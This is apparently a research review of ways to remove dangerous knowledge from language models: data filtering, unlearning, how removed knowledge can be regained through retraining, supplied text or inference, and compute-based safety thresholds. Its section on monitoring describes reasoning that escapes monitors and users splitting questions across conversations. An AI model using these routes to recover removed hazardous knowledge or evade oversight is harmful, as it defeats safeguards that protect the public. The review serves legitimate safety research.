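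The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text from the removed field, more than ten times as much as models with the older safeguards could resist. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very much in absolute terms, although they think suitable text would be hard to obtain. The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it.

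Adding false biology to the training data failed to strengthen the effect and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess well. A low score can apparently reflect unfamiliarity with a subject's vocabulary as well as a lack of facts.

These models are a poor test of how filtering affects reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions, and stopped general training once the unfiltered model could answer half of WMDP's biology questions. A model at that level couldn't run a research project with or without filtering, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would have damaged that ability.

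### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic tried filtering too, with a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on all the data and one without documents that a classifier had flagged for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents, so the filtered one wasn't disadvantaged by having less training data. Anthropic describes the models' size only as medium.

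At the setting Anthropic chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that margin. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose, and the mathematics results varied too much between settings to show a clear effect. They did not test how durable the removal was.

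It is unclear why this effect was so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much, while Chen and colleagues picked a setting that left other subjects intact. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most. The two experiments may show different points on the same trade-off. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the target subjects for filtering to remove.

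Chen and colleagues also had trouble sorting the documents. Their most accurate classifier took too much compute to run on all the data, so they tried using it only to recheck documents flagged by one that needed less compute. The model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered model. They had measured classifier accuracy on documents written by a language model, which probably differed enough from real training documents to make the measurement misleading.

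### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering a data set removes much of its harmless text because that text shares a document with unwanted text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided some of this loss by removing individual tokens rather than whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. This was a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous biology while keeping the rest.

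Rathi and Radford used a classifier to mark each token as medical or not, based on the words on both sides of it. Context matters because "virus", for example, can refer to a disease or a computer program. They then either let the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a blank marker. At the same level of medical knowledge, these models kept more biology knowledge than models trained on data with whole documents removed.

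The largest model with blanked-out tokens scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not change noticeably. When it wrote its own answers to health questions, they were roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

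Rathi and Radford also measured how the effect changed with model size. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model had used about 7,000 times that amount. Filtering whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30, and both factors grew with model size. These factors measure how little medicine the models learned, not how much computing power it would take to teach it to them later.

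Removal became less durable as the models grew. All of them regained the missing knowledge with less retraining in proportion to their original training. Durability fell fastest for RMU, and at the largest size an RMU model needed only a thirteenth as much retraining text as the model with blanked-out tokens.

Removing medical knowledge doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning which questions to refuse. The model with blanked-out tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. The model trained without whole medical documents did much worse, and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

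### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) lets a model learn the unwanted knowledge but confines it to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text.

The researchers reserved part of every layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. On biology articles, the model made its predictions as usual, but training updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles in the normal way, and at the end they set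 the reserved weights to zero.

The method doesn't need perfect labels. An article about a medicine may contain plenty of biology without being labelled as biology. But once the reserved weights have become good at biology, unlabelled biology tends to update them more than other text does, so part of what the model learns from it is also removed at the end.

Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the model became about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though all of these models are tiny.

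In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The SGTM model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model. In the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. On general subjects, it did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computing power.

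The researchers then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed. The table also includes a model they had treated with RMU.

| Removal method | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was therefore seven times as durable as RMU but no more durable than strict filtering. Its main advantage over strict filtering is that it keeps more knowledge of medicine and chemistry while removing at least as much biology. The models were too small to answer WMDP questions, so Shilov and colleagues judged them by how well they predicted text. A model that predicts biology articles badly probably knows less biology, but this measure doesn't show which tasks it could still do.

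### Larger models and gpt-oss

The models in the 2026 removal experiments are not much closer in size to frontier models than those in earlier experiments. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in whether their training data included a dangerous subject.

The nearest case is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with roughly 120 billion parameters that anyone can download and retrain. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish the details of the filter or what effect it had.

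Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. The conference version reports that the retrained model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model released a few months earlier. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in either field. METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

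This is a much more demanding test than a score on WMDP, but it gives little information about the filter. OpenAI did not compare the model with an unfiltered version, so the result may mean that gpt-oss-120b was less capable than o3 in general. The cyber result slightly supports this explanation, since the filter mainly targeted biosecurity and the model stayed below High in cyber too.

Filtering could become either easier or harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a filter of the same quality has a larger effect on a bigger model, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that larger models may need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. As an early instance of such learning, Rathi and Radford mention that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional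 scraps in its English training documents. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous fact from a few documents that the filter missed.

### Why facts come out more easily than skills

Filtering works best for knowledge that appears in few places. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why it succeeded with specialised biology, while other researchers had mixed results filtering out toxic or otherwise harmful text. A model usually learns a scientific fact from a small share of its training documents, but it can learn a tendency such as rudeness, which doesn't depend on any particular fact, from many kinds of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

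Examples of reasoning are spread even more widely through the data. A filter could remove most sentences about sulphur poisoning copper, but a model could still learn the methanol chemist's idea of comparing two samples from medical trials, accounts of software faults, detective stories or advice on why a lawn is dying at one edge. A developer who removed all such text would have very little left to train on.

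This means that a model will probably keep its reasoning ability when a developer removes a narrow set of facts, but also that removing facts will not remove a dangerous skill that depends mostly on reasoning. Skills depend on both facts and reasoning to varying degrees. Some require rare details, such as the settings of a particular instrument, while others combine steps that a model practises in harmless work, as Opus 5's cyber scores suggest.

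Biology models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text are a harder case. Some developers have left the genomes of certain viruses out of these models' training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval to check how well this works. The tests showed that the omission was often not a strong barrier. In some cases the models could quickly regain the missing knowledge, and their internal activity already contained some information relevant to the excluded viruses.

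A plausible explanation is that these models learn general patterns more than separate facts. All known life uses nearly the same genetic code, and viruses rely on their hosts to read it. A model that has learned how sequences work in other organisms has therefore learned much that also applies to a virus it has never seen. If this is right, filtering protects less well when the remaining data also contain the patterns behind the unwanted ability.

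### When harmful and useful science overlap

Removing knowledge does the most damage when harmless work needs the same knowledge as harmful work. Knowing how a virus enters a cell, for example, is useful to someone who designs vaccines or gene therapies. A filter can sort documents by subject, but any fact it removes is lost to every user.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether overlap between a model's representations of different subjects also makes unlearning more damaging. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia articles, using SGTM for a different share of the training in each. They never deleted the reserved weights, so that the models would all contain knowledge of biology but differ in how much their representations of it overlapped with those of other subjects.

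They then applied three unlearning methods to all six models. With RMU and one other method, the models with the least overlap lost only about a quarter as much general knowledge as the ordinary model for the same amount of biology removed. With the third method, the advantage was small. Wybitul and colleagues point out that changing how a model trains may alter more than the overlap. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same each time, so the result is good evidence that overlap itself causes some of the damage.

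Scores fell more in medicine, chemistry and environmental science than in distant subjects such as history. These three subjects share the most with biology, and Wybitul and colleagues did not include them in the text that the unlearning methods protected. Chen and colleagues saw similar damage when they filtered too aggressively, and biology scores fell slightly when Rathi and Radford removed medicine. An average over all subjects can hide this damage. If a model lost 10 points in two of MMLU's 57 subjects and nothing elsewhere, its average would fall by only about 0.35 points, even if a vaccine laboratory needed those two subjects.

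In cybersecurity, attack and defence overlap so closely that it may be impossible to remove one without the other. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question for data filtering. A model that couldn't recognise a security flaw would probably write less secure software.

Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer could reduce this drawback by offering two versions, one without the dangerous knowledge for most people and a full one for approved researchers. SGTM can produce both in one training run, since the model is complete until the developer deletes the reserved weights. The developer would still have to protect the full version from theft and misuse, but fewer people would have access to it.

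## Can a model that reasons well work out what was removed?

A model can use removed knowledge when someone gives it the text, and it can sometimes deduce a removed fact from related facts it still has. Researchers have good evidence for both, mostly from small models and simple facts. Facts that people first learned by experiment are probably much harder to recover. Researchers have largely not tested whether a frontier model could rebuild a whole missing field of science.

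### The reconstruction argument

Two papers make versions of the same argument against relying on removal: Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, and Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

Premise 1: A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model keeps the ordinary knowledge that harmless work needs.

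Premise 2: That ordinary knowledge, together with whatever a user or an experiment adds to it, is enough to work out the dangerous knowledge.

Premise 3: The model reasons well enough to do so.

Conclusion: The model can recover the dangerous knowledge, so removing it doesn't show that the model is unable to do the harmful thing.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the first two premises with animals. Suppose a model knows that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer deletes the concept of a tiger so that the model will never reason about tigers. But the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can reintroduce the concept by describing a big striped cat. A better deletion method wouldn't help, because even a model that had never read about tigers could follow the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers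 also have to screen the model's inputs and outputs.

The tiger example makes the argument look stronger than it is. The tiger is defined only as a big striped cat, so a user who gives that description has already supplied everything that was missing. Most scientific knowledge doesn't fit into one sentence, and a user who lacks it can't describe it.

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge and is therefore spread more widely through a model's weights. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. Opus 5's progress at cyberattack fits this example, although its training data probably still included writing about security.

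Premise 1 is hard to dispute for any model that a developer wants to sell to scientists. The other two premises depend on whether the model gets the missing information from a user or a search tool, infers it from what it knows, or finds it by experiment.

### When someone supplies the text

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest way around their data filter, which is to show the model information missing from its training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from papers on the removed biology. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The closed-book version gave a model only the question, while the open-book version added a passage containing the answer.

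The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book version. When the researchers combined filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method, the models tended not to answer correctly even when given the answer. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers retrained the models on the removed field before giving them the open-book questions.

The experiment is convincing evidence that filtering alone doesn't stop a model from using supplied text. If these small models could do it, a frontier model surely could too. But the questions were designed to be trivial for a model that had the passage, so the test mostly measures reading. Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than planning a project from a dozen papers that partly contradict one another. A frontier model is far better at such planning than these small models, so the experiment probably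 understates what it could do with the same documents.

How much this helps a user is less clear. Someone who already has the right paper has most of the missing knowledge, and the model can only explain it, check it or combine it with other papers, though that may still help a beginner a lot. A search tool makes the problem worse because the user no longer has to know which paper to look for. O'Brien and colleagues accept that filtering may protect less where harmful information is easy to find online.

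If circuit breaking works as intended, it would also stop a model from reading a virology paper for a vaccine researcher. A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and screen the documents that users upload and the pages that a search tool returns, but only while the model runs on the developer's own computers.

### Deducing a fact from other facts

Some facts follow from others almost by logic alone. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If a model forgets this but still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child, assuming he isn't her stepchild.

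Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model retains. They work out the minimal sets of facts that a method could delete to achieve this, and report how much of the closest set the method deleted. In the Flores example, a method has to delete the target and one of the two supporting facts, so deleting only the target scores 50%. They also report how many of the other facts survive.

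Researchers tried four unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The data described 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of deduction. The methods deleted single target facts easily, but in deleting just one, they either left it deducible from other facts or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. The researchers used the rules to determine what was deducible, so the experiment shows that the models kept the facts needed for the deduction, but not that they would have made it themselves.

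*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used larger and newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. When the researchers deleted only the target facts, those facts remained reliably inferable from related facts like these.

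Their own method looks for the chains before deleting anything. It asks the model about the people involved and reads more names from the model's internal activity, because the answers alone miss some connections. It discards chains that don't support the target. It then deletes the target along with the set of supporting facts that breaks every remaining chain with the lowest total weight, where facts the model is more confident of weigh more. This produced deeper forgetting than deleting the targets alone, and it damaged other knowledge less than unrestricted deletion did.

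A developer could do the same for virology, but the supporting facts would often be ordinary biology, so the zebra problem would arise again. The method can also break only the chains it finds. Wang and colleagues score a chain by the model's confidence in its least certain fact, so three facts at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99 give 0.90. This score assumes that the model makes no mistakes in combining the facts, which is reasonable for inferences about siblings but doubtful for a long scientific argument.

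A model can also recover removed facts in simpler ways. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests six kinds of logical inference, including substitution, which is the inference that if two names refer to the same thing, whatever is true under one name is true under the other. A developer who removes a fact under a substance's trade name may therefore leave it available under the chemical name.

### Piecing together hints during training

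A model can also learn something that no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by retraining GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each contained only a small hint. In one task, the documents gave distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The researchers then asked the model which city it was, without showing it the distances again.

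| Task | Hints in the training documents | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from a disguised city to known cities | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | Could define most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Coins | Single flips of weighted coins | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned the right way between a 70% and an 80% coin |
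| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |

The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the disguised one, so the model couldn't simply name a close neighbour. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked what people eat in City 50337, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food a probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. The models didn't write out any reasoning, so a person monitoring their output would have seen no sign of the inference.

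These results undermine the assumption that a model can't learn a fact unless a document in its training data states it. But the tasks were easier than working out a removed fact would be. Each city came with about 5,000 hints in much the same form, whereas hints about a removed fact would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. GPT-3.5 had also already learned about Paris, and only had to connect a new label to it. A model that had never learned any virology would have no related knowledge to connect the hints to. The functions task partly answers this objection, because models also learned functions such as x + 883, which can't have appeared very often in their earlier training data.

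In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought that models were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because those inferences would have to be much more complex. Models have improved a great deal since then. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it is given later. Nobody appears to have published results for a 2026 frontier model on the five original tasks, although running them would be a fairly easy way to see how far the ability has grown.

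### Facts that someone has to measure

A model can deduce a missing fact, or piece it together from scattered hints, only if the fact follows from something the model has. The chemist at the methanol plant could work out that a poison in the gas would damage the catalyst near the inlet first, but not how many weeks a particular batch of catalyst would last at a particular temperature. She might make a decent guess from similar batches, but she would have to run the batch to know.

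The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger replies to the reconstruction argument in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). He thinks that some information is "very hard to rediscover from scratch", even for a model that reasons very well, and lists biology, virology in particular, as an example. He gives little argument for this. The best support for it is that much of virology consists of measurements, and a better reasoner can't deduce the result of an experiment that could have come out either way.

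The reply doesn't cover every field. Roger expects that a model with enough time to think could rediscover known classes of software flaws and known methods of persuasion. A model can also run a program, see it crash and try something else within seconds. In virology, someone has to do the experiments by hand, and a result can take days or weeks. So if a developer managed to remove both cyber and virology knowledge, a model with ordinary software tools would probably recover the cyber knowledge much sooner.

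Even in biology, there is no sharp line between facts that must be measured and facts that can be inferred. In the Dyno tasks, leading models could predict some measurements from others, and the models tested with BioRiskEval had some information about viruses left out of their training data. An expert team with a laboratory could also run the experiments a model suggests. For a novice, laboratory work would probably be a serious obstacle, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests.

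*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a direct test of rediscovery. A researcher would remove a result from a model, along with everything that leads to it, and give the model only basic tools and a way to check its work. The model would then try to derive the result again, and a proof checker or a hidden set of software tests would check its answer. The test is meant to show whether models can make real discoveries, but it would also measure how well they reconstruct removed knowledge. It suits mathematics and programming much better than virology, where no program can check whether a proposed answer is true.

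### Would anyone notice?

Roger has a second reason for removing information that a model could rediscover. If rediscovery takes a lot of reasoning and the model writes that reasoning out, a monitor can read it and step in. A model that already remembers a class of software flaw gives the monitor much less to read. Roger is mainly worried about AI systems that might try to seize power, but the point also applies to people who misuse a model.

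*Reasoning Model Unlearning* offers some support for this. After RMU, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse on WMDP questions, but its written reasoning could still contain sensitive content that was missing from the final answer. A monitor that read the reasoning might catch this content, as might a user if the developer displayed the reasoning.

Monitoring has gaps, though. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can turn the monitoring off. A user might also split the problem into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, which Shumailov and colleagues mention as a weakness of teaching models that certain subjects are forbidden. They add that refusals can leak information, because when a model refuses to explain one chemical recipe, the user learns which recipe is worth looking into.

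Roger doesn't think that removing information can stop a model from relearning it from a user or rediscovering some of it, and he expects this limitation to grow as models improve. He thinks removal would help during the period when AI systems first become very dangerous and very useful, but not against a radically superintelligent one. Since he never claims that unlearning is a complete solution, he disagrees less than it first seems with Barez and colleagues, who deny that it can be.

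### Ten missing steps

A small difference in reasoning ability can have a large effect when many steps are missing. Suppose someone removes ten steps from the methanol plant's start-up manual, and a model has to fill them in from its general knowledge of chemistry. If it gets each step right with probability 0.9, it gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99, it gets all ten right with probability of about 0.90. A short test of single steps could easily miss the difference between the two models, but the first would usually fail at the whole task and the second would usually succeed.

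This assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. In practice, one misunderstanding would probably cause mistakes in several steps. If each step still has a 0.9 chance of being right, this clustering raises the chance of getting them all right, up to 0.9 if the model always gets either every step right or every step wrong.

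The calculation also treats all ten steps as equally easy to infer. Suppose the model has a 0.99 probability of inferring each of nine steps, but the tenth is a temperature that the plant's builders found by trial and error, which the model guesses correctly one time in ten. The overall probability falls to about 0.09, and improvement on the other nine steps could raise it only to 0.1. If dangerous biology contains even a few steps like this, Roger's claim could hold even for a model that reasons very well.

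Feedback from experiments also changes these probabilities. If the model could check each step and had three independent tries at it, a 0.9 chance of success per try would become 0.999 per step and about 0.99 for all ten steps. With twenty tries, it would find the difficult temperature about 88% of the time. If it could see only whether the whole plant started, it would not know which step had failed. With a 0.9 chance per step, it would need about three complete attempts on average, and each might take weeks.

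Retries help this much only if the model tries something different each time. A model that keeps returning to the same design, as Mythos 5.1 tended to, would gain much less from a second or third attempt.

### No test on a frontier reasoner

The removal experiments used small models, so premise 3 remains largely untested for a model that reasons as well as Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Wang and colleagues used models several times larger than O'Brien and colleagues did, but the facts concerned characters in novels and were connected by short chains. Treutlein and colleagues removed nothing from GPT-4, which was among the strongest models of its time. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a frontier-level model trained without a field of science tries to rebuild that field.

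Unlearned models are also poorly suited to testing for reconstruction, because they often still hold the facts they were meant to forget. Roger and his co-author Aghyad Deeb retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then asked about others chosen so that learning the first group wouldn't help with the second. Any improvement on the second group would show that those facts were still in the weights. On three sets of real-world facts, the retrained models kept well over half their original accuracy, whichever unlearning method had been used. A researcher therefore can't easily tell whether an unlearned model that answers correctly has worked out the answer or remembered it.

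Testing a model trained on filtered data would give a cleaner result. A developer could leave out a harmless topic, such as copper catalysis, and then ask the model to keep a methanol plant running. It could test the model with no help, then with a library, and then with results from a test reactor, each time comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. This would require training a frontier model twice, which may be the main reason nobody has done it. Barez and colleagues point out that a model prevented from reproducing particular content may still be able to rebuild the ability another way. A failure would therefore show only that the model hadn't recovered the ability under those conditions, and a stronger model or a more patient user might still succeed.

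## Should general ability have safety thresholds of its own?

A rise in general ability is a good reason to test a model more closely and guard it better against theft, but a poor basis for deciding what people may use it for, because nobody can tell from a general score which harm to expect or which protection would prevent it. Some companies and governments use general measures to choose which models need close attention, then assess those models for named harms. This approach can miss harms that nobody has named. It can also lead a developer to clear a new model because it is no more capable overall than an old one.

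### General measures in current rules

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives general ability a formal role. Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities: help with weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It first runs benchmarks of six general abilities that it regards as precursors to these: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning, spatial understanding, advanced software engineering, and autonomy with planning and tool use. If a model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft then assesses it in more depth for the dangerous capabilities.

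Microsoft repeats this screening at several points in training, before release, and at least every six months. A high score leads to more tests, so a false alarm wastes some time and money but doesn't stop anyone from using the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also discusses such leading indicators as an early warning and ways to choose which training runs need fuller evaluation.

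Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. This protects the screening from saturation, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. A model that scores 60% on this year's mathematics test may be far more capable than one that scored 60% on an easier test last year. To measure how much ability had risen, Microsoft would need an index like the ECI, which puts different tests on one scale.

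Microsoft also has a threshold close to one for general ability, called advanced autonomy. A model can reach the High level by completing a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, while correcting complex errors along the way. Microsoft must then review the model further and add protections, even if nobody has shown that it can help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

The European Union uses general ability to decide which models carry the heaviest duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate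 a model as posing systemic risk if its training took fewer.

At the next stage, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the law, specifies four risks that they must always consider: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It puts general abilities, such as learning new tasks, long-horizon planning and using tools, on a separate list of possible sources of risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters explain that they wrote these rules for only about 5 to 15 companies, because the law ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities.

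California's SB 53 also uses training compute to define a frontier model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing the risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Compute therefore helps determine who needs a framework, while the companies' own frameworks largely define which capabilities are too dangerous.

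METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for developers still behind the frontier. Its conditions for calling a model safe include staying below a "General Capability Threshold" and, separately, below thresholds for hazardous abilities. METR gives the frontier of early 2024 as an example of the general threshold. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, also proposes two triggers, one based on capability and one on safety benchmarks.

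Requiring both a general threshold and hazard tests makes sense for a good reason. A model trained mostly on virology might be dangerous despite having little general ability, so a general threshold would miss it. A much more capable model might pass every hazard test because the developer hadn't thought of the right one.

### Why compute is a weak proxy

Developers can estimate training compute before a model exists, which is a large advantage over any test. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of ability when the law took effect in 2024. EU lawmakers expected the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved, and to supplement it with benchmarks. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

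A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024, an equally capable model would take a quarter of that in 2026, and the law would not presume that the newer model posed systemic risk.

Compute also has very different effects depending on how the developer uses it. The early and later snapshots of Mythos Preview were presumably the same size, but the later one was much better at cyberattacks. An operation used on difficult programming exercises probably adds more to that skill than one used on predicting ordinary web text. The EU's total sensibly includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but it counts every operation equally.

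Some of the computing power that makes a model dangerous is used after training, such as when a user lets the model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. A threshold on training compute does not count this, so it treats a model that answers at once the same as one that works on a problem for a day.

Compute is even less useful for comparing frontier models, because they have probably all passed the EU's threshold. Ren and colleagues found a strong correlation between compute and WMDP biology scores, but in a mixed group of older models, some of them very small, so it is little help in judging whether Opus 5 is more dangerous than Mythos 5.

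The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has the opposite weakness from its compute figure, because it moves with the frontier. A new model that only matches the best models of 2024 doesn't meet the definition in 2026, but it can give a novice as much help with a known weapon as those models could. METR's fixed comparison with early 2024 seems better for that kind of harm. A moving standard makes more sense for finding new dangers, which will probably appear first in the most capable models.

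### Automated research outside AI

One of Anthropic's named categories comes close to general scientific reasoning. It covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

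The published threshold covers only AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also reached if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably as a result of automating AI research.

For Opus 5, Anthropic relied most on its employees' daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. By its internal measures, AI was speeding up the company's work, but by less than a sustained doubling of the overall pace. Most of the gain was in carrying out engineering work, and less was in research judgement. Anthropic publishes few of these measures, for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't check how far below a doubling the speedup was.

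Anthropic concluded from this that the whole threat model did not apply to Opus 5. For energy, robotics and weapons, that conclusion also assumes that AI systems will not transform research in those fields before they transform AI research. This is fairly plausible, because current models are particularly good at programming and AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers. Anthropic can also observe its own staff much more easily than it can observe a laboratory elsewhere.

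But the same model can speed up two fields by different amounts. Suppose AI researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs to finish, and a model makes the rest of their work four times as fast. A ten-week project then takes 5 weeks of waiting and 1.25 weeks of work, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. In a field where waiting takes up only a fifth of the time, a ten-week project would take 2 weeks of waiting and 2 weeks of work, so it would go 2.5 times as fast. That field would pass the doubling mark while AI research stayed below it.

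Energy and robotics researchers probably spend more time waiting for physical equipment than AI researchers do, so they may gain less from AI. Weapons research that relies mainly on simulation could gain more. A threshold on AI research alone doesn't measure these differences, and Anthropic cites no measurements from the other fields in its decision on Opus 5. It tests models on organic chemistry and protein design, but reports those scores in a separate part of the system card, as general capabilities.

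A developer could fill some of this gap without testing weapons research directly, by asking teams working on batteries, catalysts or robot control to record how long their projects take with and without a model. If projects in several unrelated fields took much less time with the model, improved general scientific reasoning would be a likely explanation, and the developer would have good reason to look at the more dangerous fields.

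### When the AI research tests saturated

Anthropic used to rely on a suite of automated tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research. If a model failed tasks that a skilled person could finish in a few hours or a working week, Anthropic could be confident that the model lacked abilities probably needed to speed up research meaningfully. The table shows some results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Each threshold corresponds to an estimated number of hours of human work.

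| Task | Threshold | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a specialised piece of code | 300× (40 hours) | 430.93× | 449.46× |
| Forecasting, by size of error | below 5.3 (40 hours) | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Speeding up language-model training, harder version | above 4× (4–8 hours) | 8.36× | 14.19× |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | above 12 (4 hours) | 29.55 | 31.3 |
| Building a new compiler, share of complex tests passed | 90% (40 hours) | 85.3% | 80.91% |

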